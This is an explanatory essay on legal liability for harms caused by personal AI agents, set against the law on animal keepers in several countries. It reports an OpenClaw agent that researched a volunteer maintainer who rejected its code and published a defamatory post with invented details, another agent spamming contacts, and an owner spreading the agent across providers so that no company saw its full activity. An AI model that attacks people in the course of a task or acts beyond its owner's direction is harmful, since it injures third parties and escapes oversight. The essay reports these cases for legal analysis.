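# Holding individual owners liable for harms caused by their personal AI agents

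## What personal AI agents do, and who can be sued when one causes harm

A personal AI agent is an AI system that a private person sets to act for them, with access to accounts, money or other people's systems. Unlike a chatbot, which writes replies for its user to read, an agent sends emails, places orders or changes code, often with nobody watching. Its owner is the person who sets it up, directs it and benefits from it, whether or not they hold legal title to the software. Its developer is the company or person that makes the AI model or the agent software. When an agent harms a stranger who has no contract with the owner or developer (the victim), courts must for now decide who bears the loss mostly by applying general rules about people, products and companies. Some lawyers would also apply the rules on dogs and other animals, which, like agents, can cause harm but cannot be sued for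 it.

Some owners run the agent themselves. OpenClaw, a free open-source program that spread in early 2026, runs on the owner's own machine and can use AI models from several companies. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used it to prepare a morning news digest and then gave it access to his text messages. It sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The random contacts matter here because the agent that spammed them belonged to someone else. Actuarial Review's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* recounts an incident in which OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, but that loss fell on the owner herself.

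Other people use an agent that a company hosts. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an Assistant that can shop for its user. According to a court's account quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The company hosting an agent therefore takes part in each step and is easy for a victim to find, whereas the owner may be the only party behind a self-run agent.

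### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The maintainers want a human behind every contribution who can show that they understand it, and they had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh's "prejudice" (Willison, 2026).

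The post was about 1,100 words long. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent used his record of contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, searched the wider internet for personal information about him, attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. It later posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

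In a second post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh, which it admitted AI had fabricated. A court would have to decide whether the agent's owner is liable for that further harm, since the newsroom's own carelessness came between the agent's actions and the false quotations.

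Nobody claimed the agent until its owner came forward anonymously, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates to mid-February. Shambaugh published the owner's explanation along with the agent's configuration. The owner called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the owner's personal data out of its reach. The owner also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

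The agent had loose instructions to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, manage its own schedule, and blog often so that the owner could read about its work instead of receiving messages. The owner said that supervision consisted of replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the owner usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the owner told it "you should act more professional". The owner denied ordering the post or reading it before it was published. The published denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests a missing "not", but a victim's lawyer would certainly ask the owner about it.

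A plain-text file called SOUL.md defines an OpenClaw agent's personality, and both the owner and the agent can edit it. MJ Rathbun's file contained the lines "Your a scientific programming God!", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Its only firm limits were a crude instruction not to be obnoxious and another not to leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game". The file did not tell the agent to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The owner did not know when some of the combative lines were added.

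Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the owner directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. These are one victim's estimates, though carefully argued. He cites 59 hours of continuous activity and long, researched posts that appeared faster than a person could have produced them as evidence that the agent acted on its own. The case for autonomy is weaker because nobody can verify the owner, and outsiders have logs only of the agent's public actions. The owner also kept the agent running for six days after the post appeared and did not explain why, which may matter more for liability. Even if the owner could not have foreseen the attack, they knew about it once the agent reported the criticism.

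According to Shambaugh's last post, the agent had an owner throughout, who configured it, exchanged messages with it and could stop it. This contradicts Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, who uses the case in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* as an example of an agent that "didn't have an owner". Shambaugh had no name to put on a claim because the owner did not give one. He had found clues to the person's location but withheld them because he did not want a witch hunt.

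Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many such agents are running. Shambaugh wrote in February that the software had reached "hundreds of thousands of personal computers", but he gave no source, and the figure is now ten months old in a fast-changing field.

### What a victim has to prove

Tort law is the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause outside any contract. The ordinary tort claim has four parts. The defendant must have owed the victim a duty to take care, and must have breached it by doing less than a reasonable person would have done. The breach must have caused the harm, which courts usually test by asking whether the harm would have happened without the breach and whether harm of that kind was foreseeable. Finally, there must be damage of a kind the law compensates. This last requirement can be an obstacle for people harmed by software, because courts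 award damages for injuries and broken property much more readily than for purely financial loss.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. An owner who gives an agent a bank login and never checks what it does may well be negligent. But if the owner took every sensible precaution, the victim may get no compensation for an equally large loss, because the owner was not negligent.

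Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove causation and damage. The law applies strict liability only to particular categories of things or activities, and much of the argument about personal AI agents is over whether they should become one of those categories.

Product liability makes the maker of a product liable for harm caused by a defect in it. In England, this liability is strict under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Act currently covers AI only inside physical products such as robots. Pure software probably does not count as "goods", although the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the point. Someone harmed in England by a program like OpenClaw would therefore probably have to show that the developer was careless.

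Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for another person's wrong. The standard example is an employer who pays for harm caused by an employee's negligence at work, even though the employer was not at fault. The doctrine seems well suited to an AI agent that acts on its owner's behalf.

### Where an owner stands in England and California

English lawyers have rejected applying vicarious liability to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement on non-deliberate AI harms in July 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) sets out the reasoning on vicarious liability. One party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable for the harm. An AI is not a legal person and cannot be liable, so its owner cannot be vicariously liable for it. A claim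 against the owner must rest on the owner's own fault.

The taskforce allows for one other route to liability, breach of a "non-delegable" duty, which is a duty to protect someone that cannot be discharged by handing the job to somebody or something else. Its examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. If an AI causes harm that the party had a duty to prevent, the party is likely to be liable even if using the AI was reasonable. Private owners will seldom owe such a duty to strangers on the internet, so most victims will have to rely on negligence.

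In negligence, the taskforce considers a careless user likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and the developer of a general-purpose model less likely, in most circumstances, to be liable for uses it could not foresee. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to agents, in which the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability would depend largely on what the system could do, how much autonomy it had, and how closely someone supervised it or should have. A private person who runs an agent fits the word "deployer" reasonably well, though the law firms that summarise the statement write mostly about businesses.

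Harm from an agent becomes more foreseeable once similar incidents have been reported. MJ Rathbun's owner could argue that nobody expected a coding agent to publish an attack on a volunteer, and Shambaugh himself called the case the first of its kind. That argument is much weaker for an owner who gives similar instructions to a similar agent today.

Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that in the real world there is always "a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI". But he acknowledged the question of what happens when that decision was reasonable and the AI causes harm anyway. If nobody was at fault, and the 1987 Act doesn't apply because there is no physical product, the victim bears the loss.

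Shambaugh's injury was to his reputation, so his more obvious claim would be defamation, which has its own rules. The taskforce would treat as a publisher anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Mishcon de Reya lists two facts that make this more likely: a person reviewed the AI's output before it appeared, or a business deployed the AI in order to publish to the public. Neither applies to a hobbyist who let an agent blog without reading its posts. Awkwardly, the first also seems to make an owner who never checks the output safer than one who does. Still, this owner told the agent to blog often and to respond however it wanted. A court could reasonably call that authorisation in advance, and the taskforce's statement would not prevent this because it doesn't bind courts.

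California bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm, according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The legislature adopted the bill that added this section, AB 316, on 9 September 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Civil Code to address Artificial Intelligence defences in civil actions* records, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The section makes no exception for private people who used AI, so it covers owners.

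AB 316 has a limited effect. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an official analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no example of a defendant winning by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, though it did find an attempt. Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay the misled passenger $812.02. The analysis also stresses that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. Californian law already made everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person, and AB 316 does not change that standard.

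Two business groups, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had opposed AB 316 because courts might read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, meets that objection by letting defendants offer evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of others (their percentage share of responsibility for the loss). An owner in California can therefore argue that no reasonable person would have expected the agent to act as it did, but not that the agent acted by itself. Evidence that the agent was unpredictable would support either argument, so how much AB 316 changes for owners depends on how strictly judges distinguish the two.

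### What the courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled against a private owner for harm that a personal AI agent did to a stranger. The existing decisions concern companies. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the judges treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. In the United States, a court has allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers.

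The closest ruling on a personal agent came on 4 August 2026 from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Amazon had sued Perplexity because Comet's Assistant entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts without Amazon's authorisation. In March a district judge sided with Amazon and granted a preliminary injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that the agent is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026) and that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

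Perplexity won because the court attributed the agent's act to the user rather than the company. If other courts apply that reasoning in tort cases, a victim will find it easier to argue that the owner did whatever the agent did. But the panel did not hold that any user had broken the law or owed anyone money. It interpreted one statute at a preliminary stage and sent the case back, and *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the opinion as tightly confined to that issue.

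American lawyers also seem readier than the English taskforce to hold the owner liable through agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. The Actuarial Review article cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because AI agents lack intentions, responsibility belongs to the principal, the person or company an agent acts for. According to PYMNTS, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the company or individual that deployed the agent authorised its conduct. MJ Rathbun's owner might do better under that test than under negligence. The owner had given the agent general permission to blog and reply but, if the denial is true, had never authorised this post. The negligence case against the owner looks stronger, because the owner gave a combative agent a public platform and hardly supervised it.

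## When the keeper of an animal must pay

When a dog bites a stranger, the person in charge of it may have done nothing obviously wrong. Courts faced this problem long before software agents existed, and they responded by making the animal's keeper, usually its owner or whoever has control of it, pay under certain conditions. In common-law countries, the keeper must pay if the animal belongs to a wild species, if it belongs to a tame species but the keeper knew this one was dangerous, if a statute removes the need for that knowledge, or if the keeper was careless.

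### Wild animals

The common law, the judge-made law that the United States and many other countries inherited from England, sorts animals by kind. The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does. The victim does not have to show that the keeper knew this particular animal was dangerous, because the law presumes that anyone who keeps a tiger knows tigers are dangerous.

In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 replaced these common-law rules but kept the division between wild and tame under different names. A "dangerous species" must meet two conditions. First, it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands. Second, its fully grown animals are normally likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords gave the tiger as an animal that meets both conditions and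 the horse as one that fails the first, even though a horse can seriously hurt someone. Lord Nicholls added that the keeper of a dangerous species is liable even after taking every precaution against its escape, and even without realising that it was dangerous.

The individual animal's temperament is irrelevant. A hand-reared tiger that has never scratched anyone still qualifies, and a placid elephant presumably does too, since any harm it did would probably be severe. Whether a species counts as domesticated depends on what people in Britain are used to, so one that farmers abroad have kept for centuries can still count as undomesticated. A small, harmless exotic pet would meet the first condition but not the second, so the rules for tame animals would apply to its keeper.

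Sorting animals by kind lets people know what liability they would take on before they buy one, and it saves courts from inquiring into each animal's character. However, a keeper gets no credit for good precautions or a well-behaved animal.

### Tame animals and what the keeper knew

For tame animals, the common law uses the known-propensity rule, also called scienter. The keeper is strictly liable only if they knew about the particular danger that caused the harm. In *Van Meyeren v Cloete* (2020), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal described the English rule to contrast it with South Africa's own. The court gave the example of an owner who knows that their dog chases cyclists, and who is liable if the dog chases a cyclist who then falls off and is hurt.

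The New York Court of Appeals explained in *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025) that an owner is strictly liable if they knew or should have known of the animal's "vicious propensities". A dog need not have bitten anyone before, so the rule's nickname, "one free bite", is misleading, at least in New York. Growling, snapping or baring its teeth can be enough, and "vicious propensities" covers any behaviour that reflects a tendency to put others at risk. On that wording, a friendly dog with a habit of knocking visitors over could count as vicious.

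In December 2018, Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, was delivering a package to the home of Stephen and Michelle Goodfellow. When Stephen opened the door, the couple's roughly 70-pound dog slipped past him and lunged at her neck. As she raised a hand to protect herself, the dog bit her shoulder and tore a muscle. She needed several operations and has permanent scars.

Stephen testified that the dog had never growled or shown its teeth in front of him and that he had received no complaints about it. Two other postal workers swore that over several years of deliveries they had seen it snarl and slam into the window, apparently trying to get at them. They believed that anyone at home would have noticed, but at least one had never reported it.

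The lower courts dismissed Flanders's strict-liability claim because there was no evidence that the Goodfellows were home during these episodes. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, reinstated the claim because a jury could find that the Goodfellows should have known, especially since the dog had fought another dog while staying with a trainer. Michelle had also testified that the dog did not meet strangers because they did not come into the house, but she did not explain whether worry about the dog was the reason.

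A rule that depends on the keeper's knowledge is hard on victims, who must prove how the animal behaved before the accident and how much of that behaviour its owner saw. The owner is often the main witness to both. Flanders overcame this difficulty because colleagues on the same route had watched the dog through the windows. Someone bitten by a strange dog in a park will seldom have such witnesses.

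### Normal behaviour in unusual circumstances

The Animals Act kept a knowledge requirement for tame animals, but the courts have read it in a way that makes many more keepers liable. Under section 2(2), the keeper is strictly liable if the victim proves three things:

- (a) The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it.
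- (b) That likelihood was due to characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or do not normally have "except at particular times or in particular circumstances".
- (c) The keeper knew of those characteristics. What an employee in charge of the animal knew also counts, as does the knowledge of a child under sixteen in the keeper's household who is also a keeper.

*Mirvahedy v Henley* was about condition (b). Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home in Devon one night in August 1996 when a horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. The horse and two others had bolted from Andrew and Susan Henley's field after something badly frightened them. Nobody ever found out what it was. The horses pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one, then ran about a mile to the dual carriageway where Mirvahedy was driving.

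The trial judge found that the Henleys had not been negligent, and Mirvahedy did not challenge that finding. He could therefore get compensation only under section 2(2). Nobody disputed conditions (a) and (c) by the time the case reached the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

Horses do not normally crash through fences, but almost any horse may do so if it is frightened enough. Mirvahedy read condition (b) as covering this behaviour, because it was a characteristic that horses have only in particular circumstances. The Henleys argued that a horse has no abnormal characteristic if any other horse would behave the same way in the same situation. Lawyers call these the *Cummings* and *Breedon* interpretations, after earlier cases identified in *Bodey v Hall*, a later English judgment. Lady Justice Hale, who sat in the Court of Appeal when it found for Mirvahedy, had said that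 the scope of the subsection "has caused considerable difficulty".

The Lords upheld her court's decision by three votes to two. Lords Nicholls, Hobhouse and Walker were in the majority, according to Mulheron's textbook chapter on the Act, *Liability for Animals*. Under the ruling, as summarised in Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses*, the keeper is strictly liable if a horse panics and crashes through its fence, even when the fencing was adequate and the keeper was not negligent.

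The decision also weakened the knowledge requirement. If the dangerous characteristic is something every horse will do when terrified, a keeper who knows how horses behave knows of it, even if their own horse has always been calm. The Henleys were liable whether or not their horses had bolted before. In practice, an English keeper can be liable because of what they know about the species, which is close to the rule for wild animals.

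Oddly, a keeper may still escape strict liability for a danger the animal always poses, though not for an occasional one. In a passage quoted in *Mirvahedy v Henley and another*, a case summary on swarb.co.uk, Lord Nicholls considered a cow that stumbles and falls on somebody. The injury would probably be severe, but only because cows are heavy, and they are always heavy, so the accident may fall outside condition (b).

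Lord Nicholls set out the policy arguments on each side but did not choose between them, because he thought Parliament had already done so. One argument is that people who choose to keep an animal they know to be dangerous in some circumstances should bear the risk. The other is that the ordinary risks of common animals are part of "the normal give and take of life", and people should perhaps put up with them unless somebody was negligent. A lawmaker drafting a new rule has to choose, and should make that choice clearer than the 1971 Act did. Lord Nicholls called the language of section 2(2) opaque and blamed the drafter's "zeal for brevity".

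Mulheron lists two attempts to amend the Act, in 2007 and 2008, and a 2009 government consultation on clarifying strict liability, but the wording of section 2(2) has not changed. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) reports a more recent case in which a rider who fell on the gallops sued under the Act. The judge could find only that the horse had seen or heard something, or thought it had, and had shied sharply to one side. The claim failed, and the judge said that judges and academics had been criticising section 2 for fifty years.

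### Statutes that remove the need for knowledge

Legislatures have often decided that the known-propensity rule is too hard on victims, particularly in dog cases. Many American states have statutes that make owners strictly liable for dog bites even if the dog had never shown any sign of aggression. Under section 3342 of California's Civil Code, for example, the owner is liable when a dog bites someone who is in a public place or lawfully in a private one, regardless of the dog's past behavior or what the owner knew about it. The section covers only bites, so a cyclist whom a dog knocks over without biting must rely on the common-law rules.

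The idea originated outside the United States. According to the South African court in *Van Meyeren*, the common-law rule caused enough trouble that Ireland, England and Scotland all had statutes in the nineteenth century imposing liability independently of it. Under section 3 of the Animals Act, a modern example, the keeper of a dog that kills or injures livestock is liable without proof of knowledge, subject to a few defences. The Act has no such rule for injured people, who must claim under section 2(2). An English farmer whose sheep are savaged by a dog therefore has a simpler claim than a postman bitten by the same dog.

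These statutes are narrow, which is probably why they work. A court can usually decide in an afternoon whether a dog bit someone, whereas Flanders reached the state's highest court over whether the owner knew what the dog was like. But they help only the victims of the harm the legislature had in mind.

### Carelessness, and why New York changed its rule

In most common-law jurisdictions, a victim who cannot prove that the keeper knew the animal was dangerous, and who has no statute to rely on, can still sue in negligence. New York was an exception for nineteen years because of its highest court's 2006 decision in *Bard v Jahnke*.

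Bard, a carpenter, had come to repair equipment in a dairy barn. Nobody told him that a breeding bull was loose in that part of the barn, and it charged him and slammed him repeatedly into the pipes of a stall. He argued that breeding bulls are dangerous as a class, so the farmer should have restrained this one or warned him about it. The court answered that, under New York law, the kind of animal was not enough to show that the farmer should have known this bull was vicious. An owner who had no reason to know that their particular animal was vicious did not have to pay, however careless they had been.

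*Bard*'s one real advantage was that lawyers could apply it easily. But it left people without a claim even when the owner had plainly been careless. In one case, a dog dragged a metal bicycle rack into a busy city street, where it struck the plaintiff. The appeal judges called the result "most unsatisfactory" but felt bound to reject the negligence claim. In another case, a trial judge asked why somebody injured by an unleashed dog should not even have a day in court.

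The Court of Appeals made exceptions that created new anomalies. In 2013 it allowed a driver who had hit a stray cow to sue in negligence over a neglected fence, but two years later it refused to extend the exception to dogs. It also held that a veterinary clinic could be liable in negligence for harm by an animal in its care, because a clinic is well equipped to anticipate aggression. Owners kept their protection from negligence claims, even though they had chosen the animal and lived with it.

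In *Flanders* the court overruled *Bard* on this point, and none of the seven judges dissented. Its main reason was that the law expects people to take reasonable care in nearly everything else they do, from riding a bicycle to manufacturing machinery. The old rule also gave owners little reason to learn what their animals were like, since they were liable only if they knew or should have known of a vicious tendency. New York also differed from most other states. As of 2015, 36 states expressly recognised negligence as a separate claim for injuries by animals, and the court believed that the number had not changed.

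A victim in New York can now bring either claim or both. The new negligence claim follows the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential but non-binding summary of American law. One of its comments requires owners to realise that even gentle animals can be dangerous "under particular circumstances" and to take reasonable care accordingly. English law starts from almost the same observation, but after *Mirvahedy* keepers may have to pay when a normally calm animal does something dangerous in unusual circumstances, even if they took reasonable care. A New York owner in the same position has to pay only if a reasonable person would have done more to prevent the harm, or if that particular animal had shown the tendency before.

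The court sent the negligence claim back to the trial court because no lower court had examined whether the evidence supported it. The decision therefore did not establish that the Goodfellows were careless.

### Germany, Switzerland and France

Most of continental Europe never had the known-propensity rule. Its codes make the keeper liable by default, but differ on whether the keeper can avoid liability by proving they took care.

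Under section 833 of the German Civil Code, anyone who keeps an animal is liable, without proof of fault, if it kills or injures a person or damages property. However, if a domestic animal serves the keeper's occupation, economic activity or subsistence, the keeper can escape liability by showing that they supervised it with reasonable care or that the damage would have happened anyway. A family must therefore pay for harm caused by its pet dog even if the family was careful, while a farmer whose cows cause damage can try to prove that they were properly fenced in.

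The exception dates from 1908. The DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, has summarised a ruling on it by the Bundesgerichtshof, the federal court of justice. The judges accepted that circumstances had changed, particularly because keepers now commonly insure against the risk. But they still thought it defensible to favour people who need animals for their livelihood over people who keep them for pleasure. That distinction reflects a judgment about whose activity deserves protection, since a farmer's cow on the road is as dangerous to a driver as a pet pony.

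In Germany, a keeper can remain liable after handing the animal to somebody else. The Bundesgerichtshof (2014) held that a man could still be liable as keeper to a woman who had agreed to look after his dog in her boarding kennel for ten days. Under section 834, a person who takes over supervision by contract is also liable to third parties, unless they exercised reasonable care. If an outsider shares responsibility for the harm, section 840(3) places the whole loss on the outsider rather than the keeper. The victim can still collect from the keeper, who then has to seek the money from the outsider.

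Switzerland gives every keeper the defence that Germany reserves for working animals. Under article 56 of *The Code of Obligations* (1911), the keeper is liable unless they prove that they took all due care in keeping and supervising the animal, or that due care would not have prevented the harm. The standard resembles negligence, but the keeper bears the burden of proof, which matters a good deal to a victim who cannot find out how the animal was kept.

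French law is stricter. Article 1243 of the *Code civil* makes an animal's owner, or whoever is using it at the time, liable for the damage it causes, even if it had strayed or escaped. According to Delebecque's *La responsabilité du fait des bâtiments ou du fait des animaux*, the rule covers wild and domestic animals alike, provided the animal is in somebody's custody. The keeper cannot avoid liability by proving that they took care, only by proving *force majeure*, roughly an event beyond anyone's control. The victim's own fault can reduce the award.

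The article names both owner and user, so French courts need a way to choose between them. The Cour de cassation (2020), the highest court for civil cases, bases liability on custody, which consists of the powers to direct, control and use the animal. In that case, the parties disputed whether a bull-herder's orders to a rider were enough to give the herder custody of the horse. The test is harder to apply than it sounds, because someone can evidently influence an animal's behavior without having all three powers.

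French keepers can also be liable for animals that behave normally. In a case that reached the Cour de cassation (2019), an appeal court had held a dog's owner liable to a rider although the dog had come no closer than ten metres to the horses. It reasoned that a keeper's liability does not depend on the animal behaving abnormally, and the owner contested this. Article 1243 has also caused difficulties for organisers of traditional bull festivals in southern France. A bill in the French Sénat would change the liability rules for accidents at these events, where participants are volunteers.

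### When an outsider lets the animal out

The South African case *Van Meyeren* was an unusually hard test of strict liability. In February 2017, Gerald Cloete, a gardener and refuse collector, was pulling his trolley down a street in Port Elizabeth when three pit bull crosses attacked him from behind. He lost his left arm. The dogs belonged to Christiaan van Meyeren, whose family was out at the time.

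Van Meyeren said that he kept the gate locked with two padlocks, and that an intruder must have broken them and let the dogs out. Judge Wallis, who wrote the appeal judgment, plainly doubted this. The padlocks were badly rusted, and one was too bent to close. Nobody had seen an intruder, and it was hard to understand why the dogs would have let one tamper with the gate. But the trial judge had felt unable to reject the story, and Cloete's lawyer was content to argue the appeal as if it were true. The court therefore had to decide whether an owner must pay when a stranger wrongfully releases the animal.

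Cloete relied on the *actio de pauperie*, a claim that South Africa inherited from Roman law. It makes the owner of a domesticated animal strictly liable for harm the animal causes by behaving contrary to the nature of its kind. Roman owners could settle the claim by handing the animal over to the victim, but this option fell out of use long ago. South African judges defended the claim in 1927, arguing that victims often cannot prove negligence and that the owner should then bear the loss rather than an innocent victim. They also worried that requiring fault would lead them to the English knowledge rule.

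In practice, an animal acts "contrary to nature" when it behaves worse than a well-behaved animal of its kind should. The owner is not liable if they prove that the animal was frightened, in pain or provoked, and reacted as any such animal would. The owner can also avoid liability if the victim had no right to be where the accident happened.

Van Meyeren relied on a further exception from *Lever v Purdy* (1993). Lever had gone overseas and left his vicious dog with a house-sitter, Cohen. A television repairman asked Cohen to lock the dog away before he arrived, but Cohen did not, and the dog bit the repairman at the gate. The court held that Cohen's negligence released Lever from liability. Van Meyeren wanted the same result whenever a third party's negligence had led to the harm, whether or not that person was in charge of the animal.

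The court refused. Cohen had taken responsibility for the dog, but the supposed intruder had not taken responsibility for van Meyeren's dogs. The open gate gave them an opportunity to attack but did not cause the attack, and if van Meyeren had come home in time to round them up, nobody would have been hurt. Wallis considered that van Meyeren was in effect arguing that the attack was not his fault, which is not a defence to strict liability.

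Wallis also doubted whether *Lever* had struck the right balance. The repairman's claim against Cohen had settled without any payment, and house-sitters and dog-walkers often have little money, while a dog's owner can usually get cover through household insurance. He did not overrule the exception, so a South African owner can still escape liability by leaving the animal with a careless friend. That seems hard to justify, since the owner, not the victim, chose the friend. German law avoids the problem by keeping the owner liable alongside the minder. So does the Animals Act. It treats anyone who owns or possesses an animal as a keeper, which means the owner and the minder can both be keepers. Somebody who loses an animal also remains its keeper under the Act until another person becomes one.

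### The same horse under each system

The Henleys' case is a useful test because the trial judge found no negligence and nobody knew what had frightened their horses. The Henleys paid in England. They would probably have paid in France, and in Germany too if they kept the horses for pleasure. In New York they would probably have won, unless the horse involved had bolted before. A Swiss court might have accepted that they took due care, and a South African court would probably have treated a panicking horse as acting according to its nature if they could prove it was frightened. Yet van Meyeren would have been liable for his dogs in France and Germany, as he was in South Africa. A common-law court without a dog-bite statute would have had to ask what he knew about them.

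| System | What triggers liability | Who is the keeper | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common law, wild animals | Harm by an animal of a wild kind | Usually whoever owns or possesses it | Care is no defence |
| New York, tame animals | The owner knew or should have known of a dangerous tendency, or was negligent | The owner; others, such as a veterinary clinic, can be liable in negligence | No notice of the tendency defeats strict liability; reasonable care defeats negligence |
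| California, dog bites | A bite in a public place, or in a private place where the victim was lawfully present | The owner | Lack of knowledge is no defence |
| England and Wales, dangerous species | Any damage by the animal | Anyone who owns or possesses it, or the head of a household in which a child under sixteen does | Damage wholly the victim's fault, accepted risk, some trespass cases; care is no defence |
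| England and Wales, other species | Section 2(2): likely or severe damage, due to unusual or circumstantial characteristics that the keeper knew of | As for dangerous species | As for dangerous species |
| Germany, pets | Death, injury or property damage by the animal | The person who keeps it, even while somebody else minds it | Care is no defence |
| Germany, working animals | As for pets | As for pets | Reasonable care, or care would have made no difference |
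| Switzerland | Damage by the animal | The keeper | All due care, or care would have made no difference |
| France | Damage by the animal, even after it has escaped | The owner, or a user who has the powers of direction, control and use | *Force majeure*; the victim's fault reduces the award; care is no defence |
| South Africa | Harm by a domesticated animal acting contrary to the nature of its kind | The owner | Provocation, fright or pain; victim unlawfully present; negligence of a person in charge of the animal |

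## What breeders, sellers and victims bear in animal cases

A breeder whose puppy grows up to bite somebody usually pays nothing. By then the dog belongs to someone else and has picked up many of its habits in that person's home. Most exceptions involve sellers who failed to pass on what they knew about the dog. Victims can lose some or all of their compensation because of what they did or the risks they accepted.

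### Why the breeder usually pays nothing

In July 1968 Robert and Frances Schneble bought a female Doberman from the House of Hoyt kennel, which sold her as "medium aggressive". Two and a half years later she had puppies, and when they were nine days old the Schnebles let a neighbour's child look at them. The mother bit the child. The child sued the Schnebles under Illinois's dog-bite statute, and they tried to make the kennel reimburse them.

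Illinois appeal judges rejected all their arguments in *Whitmer v. Schneble* (1975), which the Caselaw Access Project reproduces. The kennel had no duty to warn the couple that a nursing dog may bite a stranger who approaches her pups, because everyone knows this. It was also not strictly liable for selling a dangerous product, because that liability depends on the product's nature being fixed when it leaves the seller, and a dog changes with age, motherhood and its owner's treatment. The judges added that the Schnebles could not have passed the loss back to the kennel in any case, because they had taken the child to see the dog.

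The South Dakota Supreme Court reached the same result in *Blaha v. Stuard* (2002), although the dog had been sold only nine days before the bite. Gary and Anna Stuard sold the Labrador to Chad Blaha for $50. They told him that it had once jumped up on one of their children and that it was protective of their porch. It bit Chad's sister Jessica. Her family relied on a negligence rule that applies to whoever possesses the animal, and the court found no authority for extending it to a seller. A seller's duty was to give correct information, and the Stuards had done so.

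Nine days is hardly long enough to change a five-year-old dog's behavior, so the decision makes more sense as one about control. The Stuards could no longer tie the dog up or keep it away from Jessica. One judge, Richard Sabers, agreed with the result but wrote separately that a former owner of a dangerous animal should be liable for negligently failing to prevent the harm.

English law reaches much the same result through its definition of a keeper. Under section 6 of the *Animals Act 1971*, a seller who hands over both ownership and possession stops being a keeper once the buyer becomes one. Before the sale, a breeder is a keeper like any other. A torts textbook from Oxford University Press describes *Draper v Hodder*, in which the owner of a pack of terriers was liable in negligence to a neighbour's child because he had failed to control or train the dogs adequately.

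### Sellers who hide what they know

In *Hosmer v. Carney* (1920), New York's highest court held that anyone who hands over an animal must tell the recipient about any vicious traits they know of or could discover with reasonable care. The person handing it over is not liable if the recipient already knows about those traits or learns of them before the injury.

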